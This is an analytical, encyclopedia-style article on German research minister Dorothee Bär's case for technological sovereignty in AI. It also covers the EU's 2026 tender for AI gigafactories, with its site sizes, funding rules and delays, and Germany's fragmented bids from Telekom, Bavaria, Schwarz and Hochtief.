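# Dorothee Bär on AI sovereignty, computing power and EU AI gigafactories

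## Bär's office and the EU gigafactory scheme

Dorothee Bär (born 1978) is a German politician of the Christian Social Union (CSU), the Bavarian sister party of Chancellor Friedrich Merz's CDU. She has been Federal Minister of Research, Technology and Space since 6 May 2025. She argues that Germany and Europe need their own AI capabilities and computing power, and she wants Germany to host one of the EU's planned "AI gigafactories", very large AI data centres that the EU, its member states and private companies are to fund jointly.

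Bär has been a member of the Bundestag, the German parliament, since 2002, and she held two digital policy posts before becoming research minister. From December 2013 to March 2018 she was parliamentary state secretary, roughly a junior minister, for transport and digital infrastructure. Angela Merkel then made her minister of state for digitisation at the Chancellery, a new post that ended when Bär left it in December 2021. The research ministry, known by its German initials BMFTR, is the first ministry she has run.

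### Two ministries with a claim to AI

The government that took office in May 2025 also set up a Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation (BMDS) under Karsten Wildberger of the CDU. Broadly, the BMFTR handles AI as research and technology policy, while the BMDS handles digital infrastructure and digital regulation. The BMFTR funds AI research and public supercomputers and is responsible for the High-Tech Agenda, the government's technology strategy of July 2025. A gigafactory is part supercomputer and part commercial data centre, so both ministries have a reasonable claim to it.

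On 10 June 2025, five weeks after the government took office, the internet industry association eco complained that nobody could tell which federal ministry oversaw AI and data centres. In eco's *Hurdles for the AI Gigafactory* (2025), Béla Waldhauser, who speaks for an alliance of digital infrastructure companies within the association, warned that Germany "must not trip itself up" by splitting responsibilities. He wanted a single point of contact in the BMDS. The complaint is a little inconsistent, since in the same statement eco calls the BMDS the ministry "responsible for data centres and AI" and asks only that the government involve it in the coordination. Eco seems to have feared that the research ministry would run the gigafactory bid alone. It is unclear whether the government has since formally divided responsibility for the project between the two ministries.

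### Why AI takes large data centres

"Compute" means the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI models. A model like those behind today's chatbots contains an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer processes vast amounts of text and other data and repeatedly makes small changes to these values to improve the model's predictions. Each step is simple arithmetic, but a single processor would take centuries to complete them all. Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of AI chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that calculate in parallel. The chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, so it helps to pack them close together and link them with very fast networks. They also need a great deal of electricity and cooling.

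Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computation per request than training the model. But millions of users send requests continuously, and the computation adds up. A country that wants to offer AI services from its own territory needs chips for inference as well as for training.

The EU supports two kinds of computing site, AI factories and AI gigafactories. An AI factory is a computing centre built around a public supercomputer, with staff who help start-ups and smaller companies use it free of charge. The EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). According to a EuroHPC JU presentation, there are 19 AI factories in 16 countries, with a combined investment of €2.6 billion. The most powerful is JUPITER in Germany.

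A gigafactory is to be mainly private and several times larger than an AI factory. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factory has, and put the cost of one gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more. A single site would thus cost more than the whole network of AI factories. Companies and public bodies bid jointly as a consortium, which has to build and run the gigafactory and find most of its customers.

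### From InvestAI to the call of July 2026

The scheme dates back to February 2025, when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. According to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*, €20 billion of that was for up to five gigafactories. In descriptions from that year, each site would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips.

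In April 2025 the Commission invited expressions of interest, with no obligation on either side. It received 76 by the 20 June deadline, proposing 60 sites in 16 member states. The Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025) adds that the respondents expected to buy at least three million GPUs in total. That is about 40,000 per proposal, well short of the 100,000 then under discussion, and none of the respondents had yet committed any money. The 76 responses are good evidence that companies wanted to be considered, but rather weak evidence that they could finance a site.

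The Commission planned the formal call for the last quarter of 2025, but the date slipped. EuroHPC JU needed a wider legal mandate, which the member states granted in a Council regulation of 16 January 2026, and an agreement with the governments that would share the cost. In its guidance for member states, EuroHPC JU then gave the date as "February 2026 or later". The call opened on 30 July 2026, with 18 member states, including Germany, signed up to buy computing time jointly with the EU.

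By then the plan had grown from four or five sites to seven. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* attributes the increase to strong interest the year before. The plan called for close to €10 billion of public money, half from the EU and half from member states, and at least €20 billion from private investors. Sedlák, in *Sliby vs. realita*, a report for the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, describes this as a cut, from €20 billion of Commission investment to €10 billion of EU and national money combined. That may overstate the change, because the 2025 promise was to "mobilise" €20 billion, a word that in EU announcements often includes money from other sources. Total planned investment per site barely changed, from about €4 billion to a little over €4 billion.

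When EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, von der Leyen used the larger total, about €30 billion for seven gigafactories, according to the news agency Xinhua. This was not new money. *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own* (Shelton, 2026), DW's report on the July launch, gives the same sum, split into €10 billion of public and €20 billion of private money.

### Size and money

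The 2026 call divides the seven sites into two classes. The chip numbers below are in "H100 equivalents". The H100 is a processor that Nvidia released in 2022, and EuroHPC JU uses it only as a unit of measurement. Newer chips count as more than one H100 each, so a site can meet the minimum with fewer physical processors than the number listed.

| | Medium-sized site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number | 4 | 3 |
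| Minimum chips at the start | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing at full size | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money, first phase | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

A medium-sized gigafactory could open with barely more computing power than JUPITER, a public supercomputer Germany already has, which EuroHPC JU puts at about 24,000 H100 equivalents. Only the second phase would turn it into the kind of facility the Commission described in 2025, and four of the seven sites could stop at three quarters of the number of chips mentioned then.

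Most of the public money is also planned for the second phase. The EU would contribute €5 billion over both phases if every site received the maximum, but the contracts commit it to only €1 billion, from the current EU budget period, which ends in 2027. The other €4 billion depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states and the European Parliament still have to agree. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) drew attention to this gap on the day of the launch. Once the member states have matched the first €1 billion, about €2 billion of the €30 billion headline figure will be firm public money.

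The EU also caps its contribution in each phase at 17 per cent of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, and the host country must at least match the EU's payment. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a large site therefore needs nearly €6 billion of investment in equipment alone. The consortium must cover the costs of land, buildings, electricity and staff itself.

The EU and the member states buy computing time instead of subsidising construction. They pay in regular instalments over five years, starting once the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate. EuroHPC JU had earlier intended to let bidders choose an upfront contribution to the hardware instead, but the final specifications provide only for purchases of computing time. The consortium therefore has to raise the capital first, and the public contract helps mainly by showing lenders that it already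 has one reliable customer.

### Who may own a site and who may use it

Every bid needs a coordinator, the company or public body that leads the project. The coordinator must have its seat in the EU, and EU entities or citizens must control it. The site must be in a member state, and its operator must have its seat in one. EuroHPC JU has much looser rules for the other members of a consortium. It admits companies from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial democracies that includes the United States. Most of the chips will also come from the United States, and the Commission has letters of intent from three American chipmakers.

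The public share of the computing time is for researchers, public authorities and companies, especially small ones. At a medium-sized site, half of this share is to go to ready-made working environments where scientists and developers can build and train models, and the other half to finished AI services for users without their own specialists, such as public administrations. At a large site, the split is 60 to 40. If a public customer wants to train a very large model, the operator must try to free up enough capacity in one block on a "best-efforts basis".

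The consortium sells the rest commercially and may sell to customers from anywhere. Data from the site's core operations must stay in the EU and under the law of a member state. But large customers, including the big international cloud companies, may run their portion of the site on their own terms, and EuroHPC JU exempts the services they offer there from its general sovereignty conditions. The operator must still screen all end users, including the customers of those cloud companies. If an access agreement with a non-EU entity raises security concerns, a public supervisory body must approve it in advance.

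### What a national government can decide

National ministers have no part in choosing the winners. Independent experts assess the bids, and EuroHPC JU ranks them, giving half the weight to technical and financial quality, a quarter to the scale and range of services, and a quarter to price. EuroHPC JU told governments not to discuss the content of future bids with individual consortia, but governments may hold market consultations that are open to everyone.

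A government can, however, block bids from its own country, because no site can win, whatever its score, unless the host country has firmly committed its share of the funding for the first phase. A country can also limit its commitment to the best-placed bid on its territory. Bär and Wildberger can thus make it possible or impossible for the several German bidders to win, but they cannot pick one and guarantee that it wins. The question that troubled eco therefore matters less to the outcome of the competition than whether the federal government as a whole provides the money.

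Competition for the three large sites looks strong. Haeck (2026), in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, reports that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for them. However, one project may span several countries if at least one of its sites reaches 75,000 chips. Bids that meet the quality threshold but are not selected go on a reserve list for a year, in case more EU money becomes available.

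### The timetable

Bidders originally had until 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December, after it had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest, because consortia writing a 300-page application tend to use all the time they have. The next postponement is more informative, because EuroHPC JU granted it so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. On 5 November it gave bidders for the medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) kept the deadline at 3 December 2026 for the large sites, the class that Germany is backing.

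Some of the companies have lost patience. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the planned Czech bid at České Radiokomunikace, told Sedlák that another unexpected delay did not look very professional and Europe needed to invest in AI infrastructure instead of waiting for more paperwork.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) announced a selection in early 2027 and the start of operations within 18 months. The large sites could still meet that schedule, which would make the first computing time available in the second half of 2028. Bids for the medium-sized sites are due only in February, so an early 2027 decision on them looks optimistic. The EU can award money for the second phase only after the end of 2027, and a consortium then has up to twelve months to expand its site to full size.

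## Bär's argument for technological sovereignty in AI

Bär made her case for technological sovereignty mainly in four Bundestag speeches between May and November 2025 and in a signed foreword to the High-Tech Agenda, which the cabinet adopted on 30 July 2025. Technological sovereignty here means that a country can develop, run or freely choose key technologies without depending on one foreign supplier. Her argument is about technology in general, and she has rarely spelled it out for AI. In the speeches, she mostly lists AI alongside quantum technologies, microelectronics, biotechnology, fusion and climate-neutral mobility. She gave the fullest version of her argument on 13 November and did not mention AI in it.

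### The argument step by step

Put in order, her statements amount to this:

1. Germany is falling behind. Bär (2025), in *Rede bei der Aussprache zur Regierungserklärung des Bundeskanzlers*, told the Bundestag on 15 May that the country had zero growth and was struggling to keep up in many future technologies. That endangered the economy, the German way of life "and above all our sovereignty".
2. Prosperity, security and freedom all depend on catching up. On 8 October Bär (2025), in *Rede eingangs der Befragung der Bundesregierung*, described a thriving economy as the basis for prosperity and the welfare state, and now for security and freedom too. On 13 November Bär (2025), in *Rede zur Hightech-Agenda Deutschland*, added that Germany can only defend itself if its technology is up to date.
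3. German research must therefore become German products. In the same November speech she complained of an "old game" in which Germany does the basic research while others apply it and create the value in their own countries. She wanted that to end once and for all.
4. Dependence on foreign technology is a risk. On 10 July Bär (2025), in *Rede zum Haushaltsgesetz 2025*, said that a country that wants freedom needs strength and technological sovereignty of its own. In November she added that "the situation around the microchips" had just shown what was at stake.
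5. So the state should invest in a few key technologies and remove obstacles for researchers and companies. In July she cited a core budget of €22.4 billion for her ministry in 2025, plus €6.4 billion for research and development from a special fund. At the launch event for the High-Tech Agenda on 29 October, according to heise online's *Hightech Agenda*, she called for a "decisive gardener's hand" and for at least one AI gigafactory in Germany.

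The evidence for these steps is uneven. For the first, Bär cited only the lack of growth, which can have many causes. *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands 2025* (2026), the federal government's reply to a report by its expert commission on research and innovation (EFI), added more evidence in February 2026. Germany had slipped from eighth to eleventh place in the Global Innovation Index within two years, and its spending on research and development was stuck at about 3.1 per cent of GDP, against a target of 3.5 per cent. At the October launch, Katharina Morik, founding director of the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning in Dortmund, disputed the diagnosis for AI. "I don't call that being left behind," she said of Germany's AI research centres and more than 30 highly rated companies.

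The second and third steps are both assertions. The second is not very controversial, but for the third Bär named no German invention that others had commercialised. Her ministry, BMFTR, does make that claim specifically for AI. The full text of its strategy, *Hightech Agenda Deutschland*, rates German AI research among the best in the world but finds that Germany has no large AI developers and falls well behind in turning research into business.

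Bär gave one example for the fourth step and did not explain it. She probably meant Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China had blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant that October, and European carmakers feared that production would stop. The case shows that a foreign government can cut off a supply that German industry had taken for granted, but it has little to do with AI processors or cloud services, because Nexperia makes cheap standard components.

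The biggest gap is in the fifth step. In July Bär presented the gigafactory, quantum computers and the first fusion reactor as part of the foundation for technological sovereignty, but she did not explain how a large data centre would make Germany less dependent. The strategy partly fills this gap. According to BMFTR, publicly funded research already has good AI computing facilities, while companies lack "sovereign" computing power for commercial use and find it rather costly to switch. The ministry thinks a competitive alternative could emerge if the state pooled public and private demand and acted as an anchor customer. This is a coherent case for a gigafactory, but it comes from the ministry rather than from Bär, and it is more about which data centres companies use than about whose chips are in them.

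The third and fourth steps are also in tension. A German machine builder that adds an American AI model to its products creates value in Germany but also becomes more dependent on American technology. Bär treats value creation and sovereignty as goals that go together. They often will, but she did not discuss what the government should do when they conflict.

### Changes of emphasis

In May 2025 Bär spoke mostly about catching up, and in July about money and freedom. On 8 October she wanted Germany to be ahead in all six key technologies and talked about growth and bureaucracy, without using the word "sovereignty". Five weeks later she put security first, calling the ability to innovate "existential" and mentioning Germany's responsibility within NATO.

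This may partly reflect the occasions, since she gave the October speech to open a question session and the July speech in a budget debate. When the government presented its technology roadmaps in May 2026, she returned to the economy. deutschland.de's *Bär: "Made in Germany" should be a mark of excellence in technology* (2026) quotes her as wanting "Made in Germany" to be "a globally recognised mark of excellence", and reports that she spoke of growth, prosperity and progress. She had not dropped the security argument, however. Earlier that month, Table.Briefings' *Dorothee Bär after her first year* (2026) reported that she now treated space as a matter of industrial, security and sovereignty policy.

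### Sovereignty without self-sufficiency

Bär does not want Germany to make everything itself. In the foreword she writes that sovereignty does not mean giving up partnerships, and that European and international cooperation is essential to every part of the strategy. Her ministry's definition of sovereignty covers control over infrastructure and data, confidentiality, resilience and less dependence on "individual actors and platforms". A country could meet that definition while buying most of its technology abroad, provided it had several suppliers and could switch between them.

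The ministry relies on open standards, open-source software and freely available training data. If a company can move its data and programs to another provider without rebuilding them, its current provider has less power over it. The ministry says it wants to avoid deepening existing dependencies or creating new ones.

But Bär also asks for more than a choice of suppliers. In July 2025 she said that Germany had to help shape key technologies and master them. The two ideas are compatible, since a customer with some capability of its own can bargain better and has a fallback. Neither Bär nor the ministry says how much capability would be enough.

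The government's microelectronics strategy of October 2025 contains a third idea, which is to expand German strengths where other countries cannot do without them, so that dependence runs in both directions. Critics see a weaker version of this in the government's courting of American investors. In Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026), Markus Beckedahl attacks the notion that once US companies have built enough data centres in Germany, the two countries will be too closely entwined for Germany to be at risk. He calls it absurd to seek independence through more dependence. He is criticising the government as a whole, and Bär's foreword does not commit her to the view he attacks. It does not rule that view out either, because she never says which partnerships would be compatible with sovereignty and which would undermine it.

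### American and Chinese providers

Bär's four Bundestag speeches and the foreword do not show whether she considers an American AI supplier safer than a Chinese one, because she names no AI provider from either country in them. The much-quoted line from the October launch, that the USA and China must not determine the technical future alone, came from Chancellor Merz, not Bär.

The ministry is more specific in its High-Tech Agenda, which describes the USA and China as neck and neck, with Europe trying to catch up. It lists dependence on non-European suppliers of chips, cloud technology and software as a weakness. Its list of risks includes the closed systems of a few "Big Tech" providers and, separately, China's strategy in AI for specific industries. So the ministry sees the USA as a problem because German customers already use closed American platforms, and China because it competes in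 the industrial markets where Germany hopes to do well.

The ministry comes closer to equating the USA and China in Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Technologie-Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), where it writes that both are claiming global leadership ever more aggressively and that both states support large companies seeking to dominate the world market. Germany therefore needs partners, and the ministry names the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India as examples for bilateral cooperation. The omission of the USA, a NATO ally, is striking, but the list is not meant to be complete, and five months later the government announced an AI cooperation with the American chipmaker Nvidia.

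### The AI roadmap of May 2026

The roadmap breaks the goals of the High-Tech Agenda down into milestones, each with a date, suggested indicators and a list of responsible bodies. These are the targets for economic output and for AI models:

| Target | Date | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of economic output based on AI | 2030 | none for the share itself |
| More than half of small and medium-sized manufacturers use AI in core processes | 2029 | share of these companies |
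| Four times as many AI start-ups as in 2025 | 2030 | number of start-ups (4,000) |
| Access to a capable base model in Germany | 2027 | publication, availability and use |
| At least three European frontier AI labs | 2028 | number of labs opened, private capital raised |
| At least three AI systems for specific fields | 2029 | publication and properties of the systems |
| A frontier AI model | 2030 | publication, size, benchmark results |

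The 10 per cent target is the most prominent and the least clear. The ministry does not define "AI-based" output, and none of the eight milestones under this goal measures it. Ten per cent of Germany's roughly €4.5 trillion annual output would be about €450 billion. If the ministry counted all output from companies whose staff use AI, Germany would probably have passed the target already, since by the ministry's account more than 60 per cent of employees use AI at work. If it counted only value that would not exist without AI, the target would be extremely ambitious. The largest estimate for Germany quoted in the roadmap, from the consultancy IW Consult, is a potential of €440 billion, and that is for 2034. The target is not much use for steering policy, because it is either already met or nearly out of reach depending on the definition.

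The 2027 milestone requires universities, research institutes and companies to provide access to a base model (also called a foundation model), a large general-purpose model that developers adapt for many uses. The ministry says this would show that Germany can keep up with the competition, which suggests a German model, but the wording does not require one. A foreign model with freely available weights, running in a German data centre, might be enough. Users would still have some independence, because the original developer could not switch the model off, but it would not show that Germany can build one.

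SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is responsible for the frontier labs and is to promote them through a competition called Next Frontier AI Concepts. The labs are supposed to explore new types of model and more efficient training methods, develop their own models and run real products on a large scale. The target is for Europe, so Germany could count it as met even if none of the labs were in Germany. The 2030 milestone is looser still, since it can be met by one of the next leading models, systems "or tools" developed in Germany or elsewhere in Europe with German participation. The ministry would judge it partly by benchmark results but sets no score or rank.

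The ministry wants to at least quadruple computing capacity for AI and supercomputing by 2030 and plans for a gigafactory to start operating in 2028. The milestones follow the third step of Bär's argument quite closely and the fourth much less so. The ministry intends to count start-ups, products, labs and users, but it has no indicator for how much Germany depends on foreign chips, cloud services or models. Germany could therefore reach every target in the table and still be more dependent on them in 2030 than it is now.

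All federal measures also depend on available funds. The ministry calls the roadmap a "living process", and the government plans to review progress for the first time in spring 2027.

### Objections to the strategy

The opposition has mostly criticised the government's pace. On 19 May 2026 eleven Green politicians published a twelve-point plan for value creation and technological sovereignty. *Von der Agenda zu Hightech* (Lübcke, Asar et al., 2026) mocks Bär's boast that the government had set up the High-Tech Agenda "at rocket speed", and objects that this means little if implementation has stalled. The Greens share the aim of sovereignty but want faster decisions. Two days later, in the nearest thing to a reply, the government reported that just under half of its 76 flagship projects were under way. That answers the charge that nothing is happening, but a project that has started may still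 be years from producing anything.

Members of the Bundestag had made a similar complaint in a written question that spring. They saw no substantial progress in preparation, and referred to the research ministry's web page on legislation. The Bundesregierung (2026) replied on 29 April, in a preliminary remark, that research and innovation policy had been central to its work from the start and that the High-Tech Agenda was increasing competitiveness, value creation and technological sovereignty. This is a weak answer to a question about progress, because it presents the strategy's aims as its results.

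The government counts the expert commission EFI as a supporter. It says EFI warned in 2025 that Germany and Europe were becoming more dependent and could be left behind, and repeatedly called for clear priorities and measurable criteria for success. EFI also criticised the conditions for innovation in Germany, and the government responded by pointing to planned laws to give researchers more freedom and easier access to data. In February 2026 it was still coordinating the research data law internally and consulting the federal states and associations. The government can fairly claim to have followed EFI's advice on priorities, since it picked six technologies. Its record on measurable criteria is mixed, and the 10 per cent target falls short of what EFI asked for.

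A more fundamental objection concerns the kind of AI Germany should pursue. Participants in the AI session at the October 2025 launch concluded that the country should set priorities beyond scaling data and computing power, and try to skip a stage of development. Patrick Glauner, an AI researcher in Deggendorf, argued at the same event that "edge AI", which processes data directly on a device, offered the greatest benefit in the short and medium term. It cuts costs and reduces dependence on American clouds. A year later, Glauner was one of five researchers who assessed the planned Nvidia cooperation in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026). They considered it sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software, and thought Europe had its best chance of catching up in specific applications.

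The government has responded by pursuing several options at once. Its roadmap includes a gigafactory, a frontier model, the SPRIND competition for new approaches, AI for specific industries and a European project for distributed computing close to where data originate. This spreads the risk but leaves open which options the ministry would protect if money became scarce. Bär's general argument for sovereignty is no reason to prefer a gigafactory over the others.

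## The German bid for a gigafactory

Germany's aim of hosting a gigafactory predates Bär's strategy. In their coalition agreement of spring 2025, the CDU, CSU and SPD said they would bring "at least one" of the European AI gigafactories to Germany. As minister, Bär adopted the aim in her budget speech of 10 July 2025 and repeated it at the launch of the High-Tech Agenda that October.

The coalition agreement promises a German gigafactory, which the government cannot deliver on its own because EuroHPC JU selects the winners. By July 2026, Bär was describing a German site more accurately, as a "clear goal".

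### The failed joint application

When Bär gave her budget speech, the most obvious plan, a joint application by five large companies, had already collapsed. The companies had failed to agree on one in June 2025. They were Deutsche Telekom, the cloud provider Ionos, the software company SAP, the engineering group Siemens and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland and also sells cloud services.

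The companies negotiated in private, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The most likely one is that their interests differed too much. Telekom, Ionos and Schwarz compete for the same cloud customers, and each would have had to help build a rival's business. SAP and Siemens probably had less reason to invest, because they could buy computing time from whoever built the site. Siemens now does this on a smaller scale, as a customer of Telekom's AI data centre in Munich.

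Several rivals then sent the Commission their own non-binding expressions of interest. A list of 39 questions from the Left party to the government, *Pläne für eine europäische KI-Gigafabrik in Deutschland* (Lemke, Bremer and colleagues, 2026), cites press reports of six proposals for German sites. Their backers included Telekom, Schwarz, Ionos, the Bavarian state government and Silicon Saxony, a technology industry association in Dresden.

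Bavaria called its proposal "Blue Swan". In a reply published by the state parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's science ministry described it as the first stage of a longer process that would also settle who belonged to the consortium, so at that point it was more a declaration of intent than a finished business plan. Companies in the neighbouring state of Baden-Württemberg were also forming consortia, including around the AI park IPAI in Heilbronn. *Die AI Gigafactories* (2025), a paper by the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband, supported them but called on the states to pool their efforts.

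### Did the government try to bring the companies together?

The German government says it did not urge the rival bidders to make a joint offer. The far-right AfD had asked whether it did, and Bär's ministry sent the reply on 8 August 2025. According to the Bundesregierung's *Zum möglichen Aufbau einer KI-Gigafabrik in Deutschland* (2025), a gigafactory is essentially a commercial service that needs operators and investors, so the government had not tried to steer the companies' decisions, and doing so would not have been appropriate. It had offered confidential talks to every company that approached it. The government did not answer the AfD's question about whether it had known of the competing applications beforehand.

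This restraint is defensible, because a ministry that pushes competitors into one consortium takes some responsibility for the result, and several bids give Germany more than one chance. But the restraint fits poorly with the coalition agreement, in which the same parties had promised a gigafactory.

By January 2026 the government had become more active. Lemke and colleagues cite a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt that it had invited senior federal and state officials and industry representatives to a six-hour workshop on 14 January. The aim was an "internal commitment" to direct the public sector's demand for computing power to a German gigafactory, and the government had asked the states beforehand how many GPUs they needed. Such a commitment would probably be more useful than general encouragement, because a consortium with firm orders can borrow more easily.

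The workshop took place at Wildberger's digital ministry, the BMDS, rather than at Bär's ministry. In March the Left was still asking which of the two ministries was in charge. It also asked how far Telekom and Schwarz had got in their reported talks about a joint gigafactory, and whether the government was considering taking a stake.

### What Bär left to the companies

On 30 July 2026, the day the EU call opened, Bär told Handelsblatt that the government's "clear goal" was for Germany to host a gigafactory and that the conditions were in place. "Now it is up to the consortia to prevail in the competition," she said, adding that she was confident there would be strong German bids. Unternehmen-Heute's *Bundesregierung pocht auf Zuschlag für KI-Superrechenzentren*, a news agency report, quotes her comments.

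This implies a fairly strict division of labour. The state commits money, buys computing time and argues for suitable rules in Brussels. The companies choose the site, raise the capital, order the chips, find most of the customers and bear the loss if those customers don't come. The reply to the AfD had already described much the same arrangement, in which construction plans were left to the companies and the states could support individual offers.

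According to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), the Spanish government and the Catalan regional government belong to a consortium with the bank Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Spain has thus chosen its candidate, whereas the German federal government has kept out of the consortia, although Bavaria has joined one.

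Bär was right at least about the formal conditions, since Germany had joined the scheme by the time the call opened. Whether the conditions were good enough for companies to invest depends largely on money.

### One billion euros

The federal government initially earmarked €805 million for a gigafactory from its special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality. In August 2026 Bär's ministry announced an increase to €1 billion, as *Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf* (2026) reports. The EU would pay at most €1 billion for one large site, and the host country must at least match the EU's payment, so €805 million would not have been enough to secure the full amount. That is probably why the government raised its contribution.

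The reply to the AfD put the cost of a gigafactory at €3–5 billion. Dividing the later €30 billion plan evenly among seven sites gives about €4.3 billion each. The table shows how much a consortium would have to pay if the federal government paid the whole €1 billion. The calculation counts the entire cost as spending on computing equipment, of which the EU pays at most 17 per cent.

| Cost of the site | €1 billion as a share of the cost | Maximum from the EU | Left for the consortium |
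|---|---|---|---|
| €3 billion | 33 per cent | €0.51 billion | €1.49 billion |
| €4.3 billion | 23 per cent | €0.73 billion | €2.57 billion |
| €5 billion | 20 per cent | €0.85 billion | €3.15 billion |

These figures overstate the public share. The EU's 17 per cent excludes the cost of land and buildings, so the EU would pay less than the table shows. Germany may also choose only to match the EU. For a €4.3 billion site, the federal share would then be at most €0.73 billion, and the consortium would have to cover about two thirds of the cost. The government cited the same proportion for the consortium in August 2025.

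If Germany matched the EU's maximum of €200 million for the first phase of a large site, they would together pay €400 million over five years, or about €80 million a year. The companies would therefore have to recover their initial investment mainly by selling computing time to private customers.

### Are the conditions in place?

*Ausverkauft*, Bernhard's report on a Telekom press conference in November 2026, quotes Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, as "somewhat disappointed" with the EU tender. Höttges said that the original plan had provided for 30 to 35 per cent utilisation, apparently meaning guaranteed public demand, but that this applied only to the computing part and in practice came to 10 to 15 per cent at most. Operators also had to keep 60 per cent of capacity free for the public sector, which would leave expensive chips idle. "Our investors cannot finance that at the moment,"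 he said.

His first figure fits the rules quite well, since 17 per cent from the EU and the same from Germany make 34 per cent of the spending on equipment. The public share of total costs must be lower, because a site also needs buildings, staff and electricity. The 60 per cent is harder to explain. The tender specifications split the public computing time at large sites 60 to 40 between two kinds of service, but they do not reserve 60 per cent of the site. Höttges may have meant something else, or he may have overstated the problem. He also had an interest in better terms while the call was still open.

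The basic complaint is still plausible, and it was not new. KI Bundesverband had welcomed the gigafactories in August 2025 but asked for changes that would give private investors enough security. Bär also cannot treat the tender as purely a matter for Brussels, because her ministry said in its reply that month that the government was pressing for appropriate conditions at EU level.

Electricity seems to be a smaller obstacle than critics feared. A large site at full size would use about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year if it ran around the clock at the required minimum of 150 megawatts. The Bundesregierung's *Zum aktuellen und künftigen Energiebedarf einer deutschen KI-Recheninfrastruktur* (2025) projects that all German data centres may use about 42 terawatt-hours a year by 2035, so one gigafactory would account for roughly 3 per cent.

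The harder part is getting a large grid connection in the right place, and a member of the Bavarian parliament asked how the state would manage this. In a later reply published by the Bayerischer Landtag, the state government said its site near Schweinfurt was excellently suited to a gigafactory and had the necessary space and technical infrastructure. The government has an interest in promoting its own site, but Höttges also said that location and power were not the limiting factors. His board colleague Ferri Abolhassan said Telekom could get money, land and even electricity, but everyone who offered them asked whether it could fill the data centre and earn the money back.

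The critics have a better case on coordination. Bär's ministry announced the funding while Wildberger's hosted the workshop on public demand, so the overlap that eco complained about in June 2025 remained. In November 2026 Wildberger and the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, appeared at the Telekom event in Munich. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the federal ministers called for more speed and fewer hurdles. This is hard to reconcile with Bär's statement in July that the conditions were in place, since removing hurdles is largely the government's job.

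### Who is bidding

*EU startet KI-Gigafactories* (Elektronikpraxis, August 2026) listed Telekom, Ionos and Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's IT division, as German applicants. This was premature, because no German consortium appears to have publicly confirmed a bid as of early December.

Telekom comes closest. Höttges said that if the company built a gigafactory, it would do so in Bavaria, but that it had not made an investment decision. He said Telekom did not necessarily need a gigafactory itself but wanted one for Germany, provided it could make money from it. Telekom has sold all the capacity of its Munich data centre, which opened in February 2026, and is spending almost €250 million to double the number of chips there. This shows that German companies will pay for domestic computing power. It is weaker evidence that they would fill a gigafactory, because the Munich site will have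 only 20 megawatts even after the expansion.

The Bavarian government wants the gigafactory in Schweinfurt. When the call opened, the state's science minister, Markus Blume, spoke of the "greatest interest" but promised only to examine the documents carefully. The state itself belongs to a consortium, and its plan and Telekom's may turn out to be the same project. Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, has said that if Brussels chose other sites, Bavaria would build in Schweinfurt with its own money, which would be a very large commitment for one state. In November he praised Telekom's Munich data centre because it had needed no public money.

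North Rhine-Westphalia said in July that it was in talks with two unnamed consortia and would support them if they decided to bid. One may have involved Hochtief, a construction company based in Essen. In October Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht* cited a Handelsblatt story that Hochtief was preparing a bid for a large site, negotiating with Vodafone and looking at several locations. Hochtief's Spanish parent company, ACS, belongs to the Spanish consortium, so the two companies would compete for the same three large sites and have to prepare their bids independently.

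Vodafone and Ionos have left Hochtief's planned consortium, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht* of 3 December, which is again based on Handelsblatt. The newspaper relied on three unnamed insiders, and all three companies declined to comment. It remains open whether Hochtief will continue with other partners.

In August the Schwarz Group announced a €5.6 billion data centre in Dummerstorf, in the north-eastern state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. Hesse (2026), in *Deutschland bekommt ein neues KI-Rechenzentrum für 5,6 Milliarden Euro*, puts the planned capacity at 240 megawatts by 2033, subject to permits. That is more than the minimum for a large gigafactory. Schwarz could still bid for the EU scheme, but it does not need an EU contract to build on this scale.

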